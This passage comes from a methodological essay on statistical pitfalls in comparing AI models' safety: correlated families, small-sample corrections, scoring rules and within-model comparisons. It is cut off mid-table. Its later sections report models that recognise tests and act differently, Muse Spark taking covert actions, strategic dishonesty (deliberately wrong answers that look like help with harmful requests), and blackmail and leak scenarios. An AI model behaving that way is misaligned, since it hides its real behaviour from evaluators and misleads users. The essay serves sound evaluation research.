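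Models from different families can also be similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer. Among 349 models from a public leaderboard, pairs did so more often when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. Pairs of accurate models also did so more often, even when they had different developers. If unsafe behaviour follows the same pattern, a panel of leading models provides less independent evidence than its number of developers suggests.

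### Corrections that need many families

The cluster bootstrap accounts for relatedness by resampling whole families of models. A researcher draws families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original panel, and keeps every model from each family drawn. The researcher then recalculates the correlation, and repeats the process thousands of times to see how much the correlation depends on which families are included.

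Intervals usually widen when related results are resampled as groups instead of being treated as independent. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and refusal of harmful requests under attack. Treating the 19 models as independent gives an interval from about +0.39 to +0.89, while resampling the eight developers gives +0.17 to +0.97. The association is still positive, though Wang and colleagues point out that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement was likely. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) resampled pairings of models instead of individual conversations, and its intervals became about 1.5 times as wide.

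The cluster bootstrap is unreliable when there are few families. Resampling four families can produce only 35 different combinations, and some contain the same family four times. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) used the bootstrap for its 16 families of datasets but considered it unsuitable for its six families of algorithms, and left out one family at a time instead. This shows whether the result depends on a single family, but it doesn't give a confidence interval.

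Random intercepts have a similar weakness. *Evaluating two small-sample corrections for fixed-effects standard errors and inferences* notes that a small number of groups contains little information about how much groups vary. Medical researchers have measured the consequences in trials that assign whole clinics or households to a treatment, much as a whole model family shares a training method. In the simulations of *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, the treatment had no effect, so a correct test would have reported a significant effect 5% of the time. With six groups, mixed models reported one about 8.5% of the time, and generalised estimating equations, another common method, did so 18.5% of the time. *Tuberculosis in Prisons* reports that generalised estimating equations produce standard errors that are too small with fewer than 40 groups.

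The usual small-sample correction for mixed models reduces the degrees of freedom to reflect the number of groups. But it depends on the estimated variance between groups, so it made no difference in the hospital study, where that estimate was zero.

A simpler approach is to calculate the correlation within each family. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) does this because differences between families could otherwise explain the whole correlation across its models. The method works for properties that vary within families, but each correlation comes from only a few models. If a property doesn't vary within families, the only real remedy is to test more families.

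### Using the whole tree of descent

Biologists had the same problem comparing species, which inherit many of their traits from common ancestors. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein imagined 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. If the ancestors of the two groups differed in two traits, the traits would be correlated across all 40 species, although the correlation might reflect a single split.

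His solution, known as independent contrasts, is to compare neighbours on the evolutionary tree. Two sister species began to differ only after they separated, so the difference between them is independent of changes elsewhere in the tree. The researcher divides each difference by the square root of the expected amount of change, estimates the trait's value in the common ancestor, and then compares that ancestor with its own nearest relative. A tree of n species gives n − 1 independent contrasts, and the researcher tests whether the contrasts in one trait correlate with those in the other.

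In the earlier invented example of a careless and a careful developer, each developer had a smaller and a larger model, and the larger one was 5 points less safe. If each developer's models count as sisters, there are three contrasts. The larger model is less safe in both contrasts within a developer, and only the contrast between the developers goes the other way. The overall rank correlation of −0.6 therefore depends entirely on that one contrast.

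Linguists use related methods. In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) tested a claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. When he treated 1,182 languages as independent, the correlation was 0.39 (interval 0.34 to 0.44). It was 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. He then modelled how both traits changed along the branches of a family tree of languages and found no sign that they changed together (−0.04, interval −0.10 to +0.02). The first correlation was misleading, despite the large sample and narrow interval, because large families differed for other reasons, probably connected with geography and history.

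Accounting for ancestry can also strengthen a finding. Languages that add prefixes to words also tend to put prepositions before nouns. Using a model with a separate baseline for each language family, Jäger could not tell whether this held within families, because the interval for the correlation ran from −0.67 to +0.98. In a model that used the languages' family tree, the correlation was 0.35 and the interval excluded zero.

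The tree helps because a family baseline treats all members of a family as equally related. Jäger notes that it makes Spanish as close to Greek as to Portuguese. It also assumes that the Mongolic languages, which separated within the past 800 years, are as similar to each other as the Afro-Asiatic languages, which separated more than 10,000 years ago. In his tree model, the expected similarity of two languages is proportional to e^(−λt), where t is the length of the path between them and λ is the rate at which inherited similarity fades. A tree of AI models would treat two medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B as more closely related than two Llama models of different generations.

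Older methods often kept only one language per family, which avoids the dependence between related languages but discards most of the data. Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, used 1,626 languages in 175 lineages, 81 of which had only one language. Their method treats a trait, such as whether the verb comes before the object, as a state that can switch, and estimates how often each switch occurs along the branches of the family tree. This distinguishes a trait that languages often acquire from one that is common because an ancestor happened to have many descendants. Similarly, unsafe behaviour could be common on model-sharing sites because fine-tuning often produces it, or because many people built on the same unsafe base model.

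To use these methods, researchers would need to know which models descend from which and how much change to expect along each branch. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used tags that name a model's parent to reconstruct family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that more than 60% of models on the site lack such information and proposed recovering it from similarities between the models' weights.

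Proprietary models don't have public weights to compare. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) built trees from the similarity of models' outputs for 111 open and 45 closed models, and the trees matched known relationships well. But using a tree built from behaviour to study behaviour risks circular reasoning. If two unrelated developers used similar safety training, their models might look related, and adjusting for the tree would remove part of the effect of that training.

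Models can also have more than one parent, because developers merge the weights of several models. Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their similarity analysis so that the lineage formed a tree. Training on another model's answers creates a link that the weights alone don't show. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, descend from Qwen or Llama but learned to reason by training on R1's answers. Linguists have the same difficulty when neighbouring languages borrow from each other, and Jäger acknowledges that his method doesn't account for this borrowing.

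Branch lengths may be the hardest part to determine. Biologists can often measure them in time. For models, the compute used in further training would be a natural measure, but a short round of fine-tuning can change refusals far more than a long round of training on mathematics. Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, though they compared descriptions such as licences and languages, not behaviour. If behaviour follows the same pattern, siblings change in the same direction after they separate, which contradicts the assumption that their changes are independent.

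Even with a perfect family tree of AI models, finding no correlated change would not rule out a cause. Jäger argues that such a finding essentially excludes a direct causal link between a language's population and its sounds, but the argument is weaker for AI models because a property may vary too little within a lineage to show its effect.

### When a few models produce the result

Even in a rank correlation, a model with an unusual combination of ranks can have a large influence. Suppose that two measures rank all the models in a panel identically, and a researcher adds one model that comes first on one measure and last on the other. Spearman's formula then gives

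ρ = 1 − 6/(n + 1),

where n includes the added model. The correlation falls from 1 to 0 in a panel of five, to 0.25 in a panel of seven and to 0.68 in a panel of 18. With 45 models it would still be 0.87. Related models can have more influence than this, because they tend to be unusual in the same way.

Whether R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety appear related depends on four of the 18 models in Wang and colleagues' panel. The correlation is +0.39 without the three Llama models, and about +0.7 when Claude 3 Haiku is also removed. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless but had the highest AgentHarm safety score. Removing these four models after seeing the results would be no better than relying on the first seven models. Their influence is a reason to investigate what they have in common, and to report the correlation with and without each developer's models.

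Low-scoring models deserve particular attention in studies of capability, because they are often old, small and from the same family. In one short project, researchers rephrased test prompts for 14 models. Presenting a request as hypothetical made the models more sycophantic, and the effect was smaller in more capable models. But this relationship came mostly from a few low-scoring Llama models, so it could reflect their low capability, their age, or something specific to Llama.

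The same project measured many kinds of rephrasing on three tests, and no other combination of rephrasing and test showed a comparable relationship with capability. One clear correlation among so many combinations is not surprising.

### Many tests and exaggerated effects

If none of 20 properties is associated with unsafe behaviour and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Trying several outcomes, capability scores or subsets of models also makes a false positive more likely, even if the paper reports only one combination.

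Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* applied it to 930 comparisons, of which 452 remained significant. The paper had first excluded 828 other comparisons with too little data to show a difference, because including them would have made the thresholds stricter without adding information.

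Nakao and Takemoto didn't correct for multiple comparisons, which is defensible for a study they call exploratory. Applying Holm's method to the 14 model-level tests in their paper leaves the main findings significant, including the gap between proprietary and open-weight models and the effects of size and release date in the regression. Three weaker findings are no longer significant: the simple correlation between size and violation rate (p = 0.015), the correlation between violations and over-refusal within Gemini (p = 0.023), and the trend with release date among proprietary models (p = 0.041). All these p-values are calculated as if the models were independent, so even the results that remain significant are less certain than they appear.

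Andrew Gelman and John Carlin pointed out in 2014 that significance also affects the size of reported effects. In a small study, only a large estimate can be significant, so if the true effect is modest, every significant estimate will exaggerate it, and some will have the wrong sign. The next table applies their argument to a true correlation of 0.3, using Fisher's approximation.

| Independent models | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of significance | Average significant estimate |
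|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 9% | 0.83 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 22% | 0.57 |
| 45 | 0.29 | 52% | 0.40 |
| 85 | 0.21 | 80% | 0.33 |

The last column ignores the sign of the estimate. With seven models, a significant result overstates the true correlation by at least a factor of 2.5, and about one significant result in 20 has the wrong sign. With 85 models, the average exaggeration is about 10%.

For a property shared within families, the right row of the table is the one for the effective number of models. If the ICC is 0.5, a panel of 45 models in four families belongs near the top. A correlation of 0.8 in such a panel would probably be much smaller in a new set of families, even if the researchers made no mistake and tested only one property.

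## How scoring and testing create or hide an association

Testing more model families reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't correct errors in the scores. Random errors usually make an association look weaker than it is. Errors that depend on the property being studied can create an association where none exists, and testing more families then makes the false result look more certain.

### Random error

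Suppose that a model's measured unsafe rate is its true rate plus a random error. The reliability of the measurement is the share of the variance between models that comes from true differences:

reliability = σ²(true) / (σ²(true) + σ²(error))

Random errors in the property and the outcome add to the variance of each but on average leave their covariance unchanged. The correlation therefore shrinks, an effect known as attenuation:

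observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of property × reliability of outcome)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 between them will show up as about 0.45. A researcher would then need about 37 independent models, instead of 20, to detect it with 80% power.

In the hospital study, the choice of prompts accounted for only about 1% of the variance between models, but the kind of scenario can matter more. Wang and colleagues split each test in half and compared the models' scores on the two halves. Reliability was at least 0.96 for every test they could split into many items. Their misalignment test has only two kinds of scenario, blackmail and leaks, and scores on these correlated at 0.54. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), gives a reliability of 0.70 for the two combined. Correcting for this imperfect reliability would change the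 test's correlation with capability from −0.44 to −0.53. The uncertainty interval would widen in proportion, so the correction adds no evidence that the correlation is real.

A test that is too easy can also hide differences. Wang and colleagues first measured resistance to harmful requests with a single attack template, and 11 of 22 models refused everything. The correlation between this resistance and safety on AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, was +0.50 after adjusting for capability. When they averaged over three templates, no model had a perfect score and the correlation rose to +0.72. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models averaged 4.65 for handling requests for harmful content and 4.83 for not hiding their abilities. With so little room for models to differ, a correlation near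 zero would be weak evidence about what causes either behaviour.

Graders add errors of their own. Petrova and Burden used Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader and checked 50 of its scores against human ratings. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, measured on single conversations. Random disagreements mostly cancel out in an average over 904 scenarios, but a shared bias doesn't. The human raters and the grader also rarely agreed on which failings a response showed, even when their scores were similar.

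### Adjusting for an imperfect capability score

Random error in a confounder is more harmful, because it leaves some of the confounding in place. Suppose that developers give more reasoning training to more capable base models, and that more capable base models also lead to lower unsafe rates. Capability has a correlation of 0.7 with reasoning training and −0.7 with the unsafe rate, and the training itself has no effect. The training and the unsafe rate will then correlate at −0.49. If the capability score has reliability λ, the correlation that remains after adjustment is

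ab(1 − λ) / √((1 − λa²)(1 − λb²)),

where a and b are the correlations of true capability with the property and the outcome.

| Reliability of the capability score | Correlation after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | −0.32 |
| 0 (no adjustment) | −0.49 |

The adjustment compares models with equal scores, but these models still differ in true capability, and the more capable ones tend to have had more reasoning training.

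A leftover correlation of −0.16 would usually not be statistically significant in a panel of 18 models, but with 300 independent models it would be about 80% of the time. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) found that false-positive rates could approach 100% in large samples with moderately reliable measures.

Moderate reliability can be worse than low reliability when the property and the confounder are measured equally unreliably, because very low reliability hides the false association as well as the true one. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* attributes a similar pattern to an artefact, using a derivation that lets the two reliabilities differ. Researchers usually know a model's release date exactly, though, and in that case the bias left after adjusting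 for capability falls as the capability score becomes more reliable.

The two knowledge tests in Wang and colleagues' capability composite, MMLU and GPQA, have reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.97, so random error is a minor problem. But they acknowledge that the composite may miss the skills an agent needs. If it correlated at only 0.8 with the ability that affects behaviour, λ in the formula would be 0.8², or 0.64. The leftover correlation in the example would then be −0.26, and adding more knowledge questions wouldn't bring it closer to zero.

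### A scoring rule that counts reasoning

Li and colleagues ranked 32 open-weight models and counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. This gives a model that reasons first two chances to fail, compared with one for a model that answers directly. For four models on the SorryBench test set, without an additional attack, they also reported unsafe rates based on the final answer alone.

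| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, answer alone | Reasoning on, either part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

The study counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe. By this rule, switching reasoning on raises the average unsafe rate by 7.0 percentage points. If only the answer is scored, the rise is 1.5 points, so most of the increase comes from the rule. The other 5.5 points come from responses in which the model wrote something unsafe while reasoning and then gave a safe answer. By either measure, the three Qwen models are less safe with reasoning on, and GLM-4.5-Air is safer.

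The rule is reasonable for a product that shows users the reasoning, because harmful instructions can do damage wherever they appear. It is less suitable for testing whether reasoning makes a model more willing to help with a harmful request.

The same rule has the opposite effect on Li and colleagues' conclusion about severe attacks. Under the strongest attack on SorryBench, nine models with reasoning on had an average unsafe rate of 32.5% by the rule but 16.6% when only the answer was scored. Reasoning protected many models against severe attacks even though the rule raised the unsafe rates measured with reasoning on, so its effect on the answers is probably larger than the headline rates suggest.

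Li and colleagues took a majority vote over nine judgements to make their scores more stable. All nine came from the same grading model, Qwen3Guard, so the vote would not correct any tendency it may have to misjudge long passages of reasoning.

A crude scoring method can also hide a real difference. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models harmful prompts with different framings and scored the responses with both a keyword search and a language-model grader. Both methods gave an average compliance rate of about 18% for the original prompts. When the prompt described the situation as real, the rate fell to 12.2% according to the grader but only to 17.3% according to the keyword search. Across 140 combinations of model and framing, there were 21 significant effects using the grader's scores and one using the keyword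 search. The search probably missed responses that withheld the harmful content without using a standard refusal phrase, a problem that could not be seen from the original prompts, where the two methods closely agreed.

### Failed attempts that count as safe

Because AgentHarm scores how much of each harmful task a model completes, a failed attempt counts towards the model's safety score. The measured unsafe rate is then roughly

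willingness to attempt × share of the task completed.

A weak model that attempts 60% of the tasks and completes 30% of each attempt scores 18%. A strong model that attempts only 30% of the tasks but completes 90% of each attempt scores 27%. The strong model looks less safe, although it refuses far more often. Across many such models, capability would appear to increase unsafe behaviour.

Incompetence may explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's unusually high AgentHarm safety score. The model also had trouble with InjecAgent, a test of whether agents ignore instructions planted in the data they read, where only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid.

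Wang and colleagues checked for this problem by having Gemini judge how often each model refused the AgentHarm tasks. The refusal rate correlated at 0.69 with the official safety score, so the two measures are not interchangeable. When they replaced the official score with the refusal rate, the adjusted correlation with resistance to attacks fell only from +0.72 to +0.67. Failed attempts therefore don't explain that association, although they could still distort comparisons between weak and strong models.

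Evaluators must also choose how to score invalid outputs. On InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B ignored the planted instructions in 32% of its valid outputs. Its score would be 12% if every invalid output counted as unsafe and 74% if every one counted as safe. OpenAI's o3-mini had no invalid outputs and scored 87% under all three rules, so its lead over Llama could be anywhere from 13 to 75 points. Across the panel, more capable models tended to produce a larger share of valid outputs (a correlation of +0.55), so the choice of rule tends to affect weaker models' scores more. Wang and colleagues found that their main conclusions about InjecAgent held under all three rules, but the size of the correlations changed.

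Whether a failed attempt should count as safe depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital choosing a model today may care only about completed harm. A developer who wants to know how a model would behave with better tools or more capability needs to count attempts separately.

### One benchmark, several metrics

The headline metric of R-Judge, the test of spotting unsafe behaviour in agents' records, is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it identifies. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

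F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690.

Wang and colleagues point out that this beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could to some extent distinguish safe from unsafe records. Correctly recognising a safe record does not directly raise F1. Llama-3.1-8B called 96% of the safe records unsafe, yet its published scores imply an F1 of about 0.70, roughly the same as o3-mini's 0.702. o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the safe records but missed many unsafe ones.

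The metric also determines whether the benchmark appears to measure capability. Across 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at +0.76 with F1 and +0.71 with balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. They correlated at only +0.16 with specificity alone, the share of safe records that a model labels correctly.

The metrics differed even more when Wang and colleagues asked whether models that do well on R-Judge also avoid blackmail and leaks. After adjustment for capability, the correlation across the same 18 models was +0.41 using specificity, +0.19 using balanced accuracy and −0.46 using recall. The correlations for specificity and recall are not statistically significant. A model that is quick to call things unsafe will have high recall and low specificity, so these two correlations may have opposite signs because both reflect how readily models call things unsafe. A researcher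 who tried all three metrics and reported only one could claim that models that judge safety well behave more safely, or that they behave less safely.

### When the property is part of the outcome

AgentHarm and the test of resistance to attacks both score compliance with harmful requests. Their adjusted correlation of +0.72 is therefore good evidence that the two tests agree, but it doesn't identify a risk factor, and even a perfect correlation wouldn't show what causes models to comply.

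Capability can also look like a cause of safety when the safety score partly measures skill. Petrova and Burden combined their models' scores on 37 behaviours into a general alignment score. Across the 19 models that had both scores, it correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. But their grading scale reserves its top score for responses that are "appropriate and helpful" and handle the situation perfectly, so a more skilful model could score higher without being any less willing to do harm. Petrova and Burden note that the behaviours may also go together because developers apply similar training to all of them. Scoring whether the model did anything harmful separately from how well it handled the conversation would at least remove the overlap between the safety and capability measures.

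### The tone of a question

Test items can have confounders too. In late 2025, a researcher asked 22 models from five developers to rate possible changes to themselves, such as becoming more honest or less intelligent, from 1 (strongly opposed) to 5 (strongly in favour). The survey covered 173 traits, each in a "more" and a "less" version. The researcher also scored how much each trait contributes to alignment and calculated the correlation between these scores and each model's answers across all the items. The correlation was about 0.62 to 0.73 for Claude models but only 0.04 for Grok 4.1.

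Many of the undesirable traits, such as "deceptive" and "treacherous", have unpleasant names. A model that simply prefers pleasant words will reject them and appear to favour alignment. A word's tone is then a confounder because it is related to both the alignment score and the answer.

The researcher had human ratings of how pleasant each word is and used partial correlation to adjust for them:

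partial correlation = (r(AY) − r(AV) × r(YV)) / √((1 − r(AV)²)(1 − r(YV)²))

GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.605 with the alignment score and at 0.673 with the pleasantness of the word. If alignment and pleasantness correlated at 0.6 across the items, which is an assumed value, the correlation between answers and alignment would be 0.34 after controlling for pleasantness.

After the adjustment, the correlations for all models except Grok fell by 31% to 77% but remained statistically significant. The correlations for all six Grok models became negative, and four of these were statistically significant. The remaining positive correlations may still be too high, since ratings of single words are an imperfect measure of how a whole question sounds. This imperfection can't easily explain the negative correlations, which may depend on the researcher's definition of alignment. That definition gave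 much weight to being controllable, a trait that many models rated poorly.

Even after a perfect adjustment for tone, a model's answers could still differ from its behaviour. For example, GPT-4o's answers were strongly opposed to becoming more manipulative and somewhat opposed to becoming more sycophantic, although users had widely criticised it for sycophancy.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a scenario as a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Suppose two models both act unsafely in 40% of scenarios that they take to be real and in 10% of those they recognise as tests. If a model recognises a share q of the scenarios, its measured unsafe rate is

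40% × (1 − q) + 10% × q.

If the less capable model recognises 20% of the scenarios as tests and the more capable one recognises 80%, their measured rates of unsafe behaviour would be 34% and 16%. Greater capability would seem to reduce unsafe behaviour by 18 percentage points, even though both models would be equally unsafe with real users.

The distortion can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model might behave badly in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. If more capable models did this more often, they would look less safe than they are.

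Recognising tests can create an association between capability and safety only if recognition varies with capability and changes what models do. The evidence that it varies with capability is fairly good among recent proprietary models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked which were which. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three proprietary families. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

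These scores also have measurement problems. Agentic sessions, in which a model works with software tools, made up 24% of the test transcripts but 44% of the ordinary ones. Because of that difference alone, a model that labelled every chat a test and every agentic session real would score 0.60. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also found that using a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, so they chose the best questions for each model. Judgements of ordinary transcripts also depended on which model had written them, and all the judging models rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the least test-like. Such biases can be larger than the differences between the models being compared.

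The trend is weaker in open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covered 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, but left out the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 models, including Qwen, and found that AUROC for recognising tests rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Training a base model to follow instructions raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while switching reasoning on made no reliable difference. Post-training could therefore affect both a model's real safety and its ability to spot a test.

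Much of the models' ability to spot tests also seemed to come from recognising their format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which test-like formatting no longer indicated a test, the best score fell from 0.71 to 0.62. Their six measures related to evaluation awareness were largely unrelated to one another, with only one of 15 correlations statistically significant. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to change their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (ρ = −0.79). This counts against the idea that the models in this panel that are best at spotting tests adapt their behaviour most, although framing is only one possible clue that a prompt is a test.

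OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and that related reasoning increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. EvalDetectBench cites an Anthropic report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes a similar rise in Claude Opus 4.5 despite a different training procedure. In the same talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, he says that questions about causality remain open.

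*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that a model may act more cooperatively if it infers that it must appear safe to be released. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the evaluation organisation METR raised a related concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", partly because artificial scenarios are less informative when a model can recognise them. The same post reports that Meta's Muse Spark called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and also took covert actions, so recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

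The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* found that explicit reasoning about being tested had very little effect on the behaviour of eight open-weight reasoning models. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A LessWrong thread, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes an Anthropic system card that estimated awareness from a model's internal activity and found very high rates of unspoken recognition in blackmail scenarios. Wang and colleagues' misalignment test uses scenarios of this kind. Recognition might help explain why the negative correlation between capability and safety was weaker when they added newer models, but they did not measure whether models recognised the test.

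A researcher could try to adjust for whether models recognise the test, but no available measure is good enough to remove the influence of recognition. Counting how often models mention being tested gives rates below 1% for models without visible reasoning, whether or not they recognise the test. Asking every model directly avoids that bias, but it measures what a model can recognise when prompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted. As with a noisy capability score, models with equal recognition scores could still differ in how much the test affects their behaviour.

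## Comparisons that hold most of the model fixed

Two developers' models differ in many ways that nobody has recorded, so better tests don't make them comparable. Two versions of one model differ in far fewer ways, and subtracting one version's rate of unsafe behaviour from the other's removes the influence of everything they share, including training data that the developer keeps secret.

### What subtraction removes

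Suppose a model's unsafe rate is

rate = F + bX + cZ + error,

where F is the contribution of everything the two versions have in common, X is the property in question, and Z is anything else that changed along with it. The difference between the versions is then

change in rate = b × (change in X) + c × (change in Z) + difference in errors.

Comparing two models that are mostly the same cancels out the effect of what they share, but not the effect of other differences between them. If a team fine-tunes a model on medical text and accidentally weakens its refusal training, the difference in behaviour before and after fine-tuning combines the effects of both changes, so it can't be attributed to the medical text alone. The result also applies to other models only if the change has the same effect in them. If fine-tuning does more damage to small models, the measured difference is still right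 for the pair tested, but may be different for another pair.

Random errors in the scores don't cancel either, so differences are often noisier than the scores themselves. If a test has reliability λ and the scores of the two versions correlate at r across pairs, the reliability of the differences is

(λ − r) / (1 − r).

The misalignment test in Wang and colleagues' study of AI agents had a reliability of 0.70. If the scores of original and modified models correlated at 0.6, the change in score from one to the other would have a reliability of only 0.25, so three quarters of the variation in those changes would be noise. Violation rates in the hospital study had a reliability of about 0.99, so changes in them would have a reliability of 0.90 even if the original and modified models' rates correlated at 0.9.

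### Medical models and the models they came from

The 14 medical models that Nakao and Takemoto tested come from six projects, and each has the same size, architecture and original pretraining as its general-purpose counterpart. The violation rate fell in 7 of the 14 pairs, and the mean change across all 14 was −3.4 points. A signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the falls with the rises, gave p = 0.45.

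Medical fine-tuning may still affect safety. Its result is non-significant largely because the rate rose in some pairs and fell in others. In the same study, the reminder to behave responsibly lowered the rates of 17 models by an average of 5.5 points. That is only about 2 points more than the average change from medical fine-tuning, but p was 0.001 because the rate fell in 15 of the 17.

That disagreement is more informative than the mean. UltraMedical, whose models became safer, started from Llama 3 and 3.1. The projects whose models became less safe started from the same two versions, OpenBioLLM from Llama 3 and Meditron3 from Llama 3.1. Something in the projects' own training, rather than Meta's, therefore probably explains why the results went in opposite directions. Sampling error could explain small changes, but with 270 instructions per model the standard error of a difference is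 at most about 4.3 points, so the choice of instructions would rarely produce a change of more than 8 or 9 points.

The mean also depends on which projects happened to be available. If three more teams released models trained by the UltraMedical recipe, the mean would probably fall and might become significant, even though no recipe had changed. The 14 pairs are also not independent, because several medical models share a recipe or a starting model. An unusually high measured rate for one Llama model would make every medical model trained from it look safer.

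Comparing the models in each pair estimates the combined effect of everything one team did to one model. It can't show that medical text was responsible, because the team also chose how long to train, whether to include examples of refusals and which version to start from. A team that started from the base model, for example, would have left out Meta's safety training. Nakao and Takemoto also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety, so further training on any subject may explain a higher rate after medical training.

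### When a model changes on a known date

Developers sometimes update a model offered over the internet without changing its name. A researcher can compare results from before and after the update, but the test may also have changed in the meantime. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, a benchmark of deception by AI agents, warn that providers' changes could affect both the models they tested and the model they used as a grader.

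Difference-in-differences deals with such changes by subtracting the change in a comparison model that had no update:

effect = (updated model after − before) − (comparison model after − before).

Suppose the updated model's unsafe rate falls from 40% to 28%, while the comparison model's falls from 30% to 25%. The estimated effect of the update is −12 − (−5) = −7 percentage points. The two models can start at different rates, but the estimate is valid only if their trends are parallel, meaning that without the update both rates would have changed by the same amount.

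Nobody can observe what would have happened without the update, but results from several earlier months can make the assumption more or less plausible. If the two rates were already moving apart before the update, it is probably false. The estimate also depends on whether the two rates are assumed to fall by the same number of points or by the same proportion. The comparison model's rate fell by a sixth, and the same proportional fall would have taken the updated model from 40% to 33.3%, which makes the effect −5.3 points instead of −7.

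The best comparison model depends on what else might have changed. An open-weight model stored on the researcher's own computer can't change, so if its rate of unsafe behaviour moves, the cause must be the prompts, the grader or the way the test runs. But it can't correct for another change the developer made on the same day as the update, such as adding a filter around the model, so the estimate would include the effects of both. If a developer releases an update because the model has just had an unusually bad month, some improvement would be likely even without the update, and a comparison model that had an ordinary month wouldn't show it.

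Many providers keep dated versions of their models available, and Nakao and Takemoto used such versions, including a GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024. If the old and new versions are both available, a researcher can run them on the same day with the same grader. This is simpler than difference-in-differences and doesn't require assuming parallel trends. Difference-in-differences is useful when the old version is no longer available and only its results remain.

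### Why four pairs can't show that reasoning has no effect

Researchers can narrow the comparison further by testing two checkpoints from one training process, or one model with a setting on and off. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) did both to find out why some models fake help with harmful requests by giving answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. The researchers gave more than 80 models harmful questions and asked them to choose between faking, refusing and complying. Faking correlated only weakly with capability (0.21 among 41 models, p = 0.18), and rates differed widely even within model families.

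One comparison used five pairs of checkpoints from the Tülu and MiroThinker models. In each pair, the earlier checkpoint had learned from example answers, and the later one had also had preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The average faking rate was 3.0% before preference training and 2.6% after. The rate rose from 0.6% to 8.0% in one pair, fell in two, and stayed at zero in the other two. The fall from 7.2% to zero in the 70-billion-weight Tülu model may be partly due to chance, because the earlier checkpoint's rate varied greatly between repeated runs.

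To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers ran four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off. They count these as eight models, but the two at each size have the same weights.

| Qwen3 model | Faking, reasoning off | Faking, reasoning on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 3.4% | 0.0% | −3.4 |
| 8B | 2.1% | 0.3% | −1.8 |
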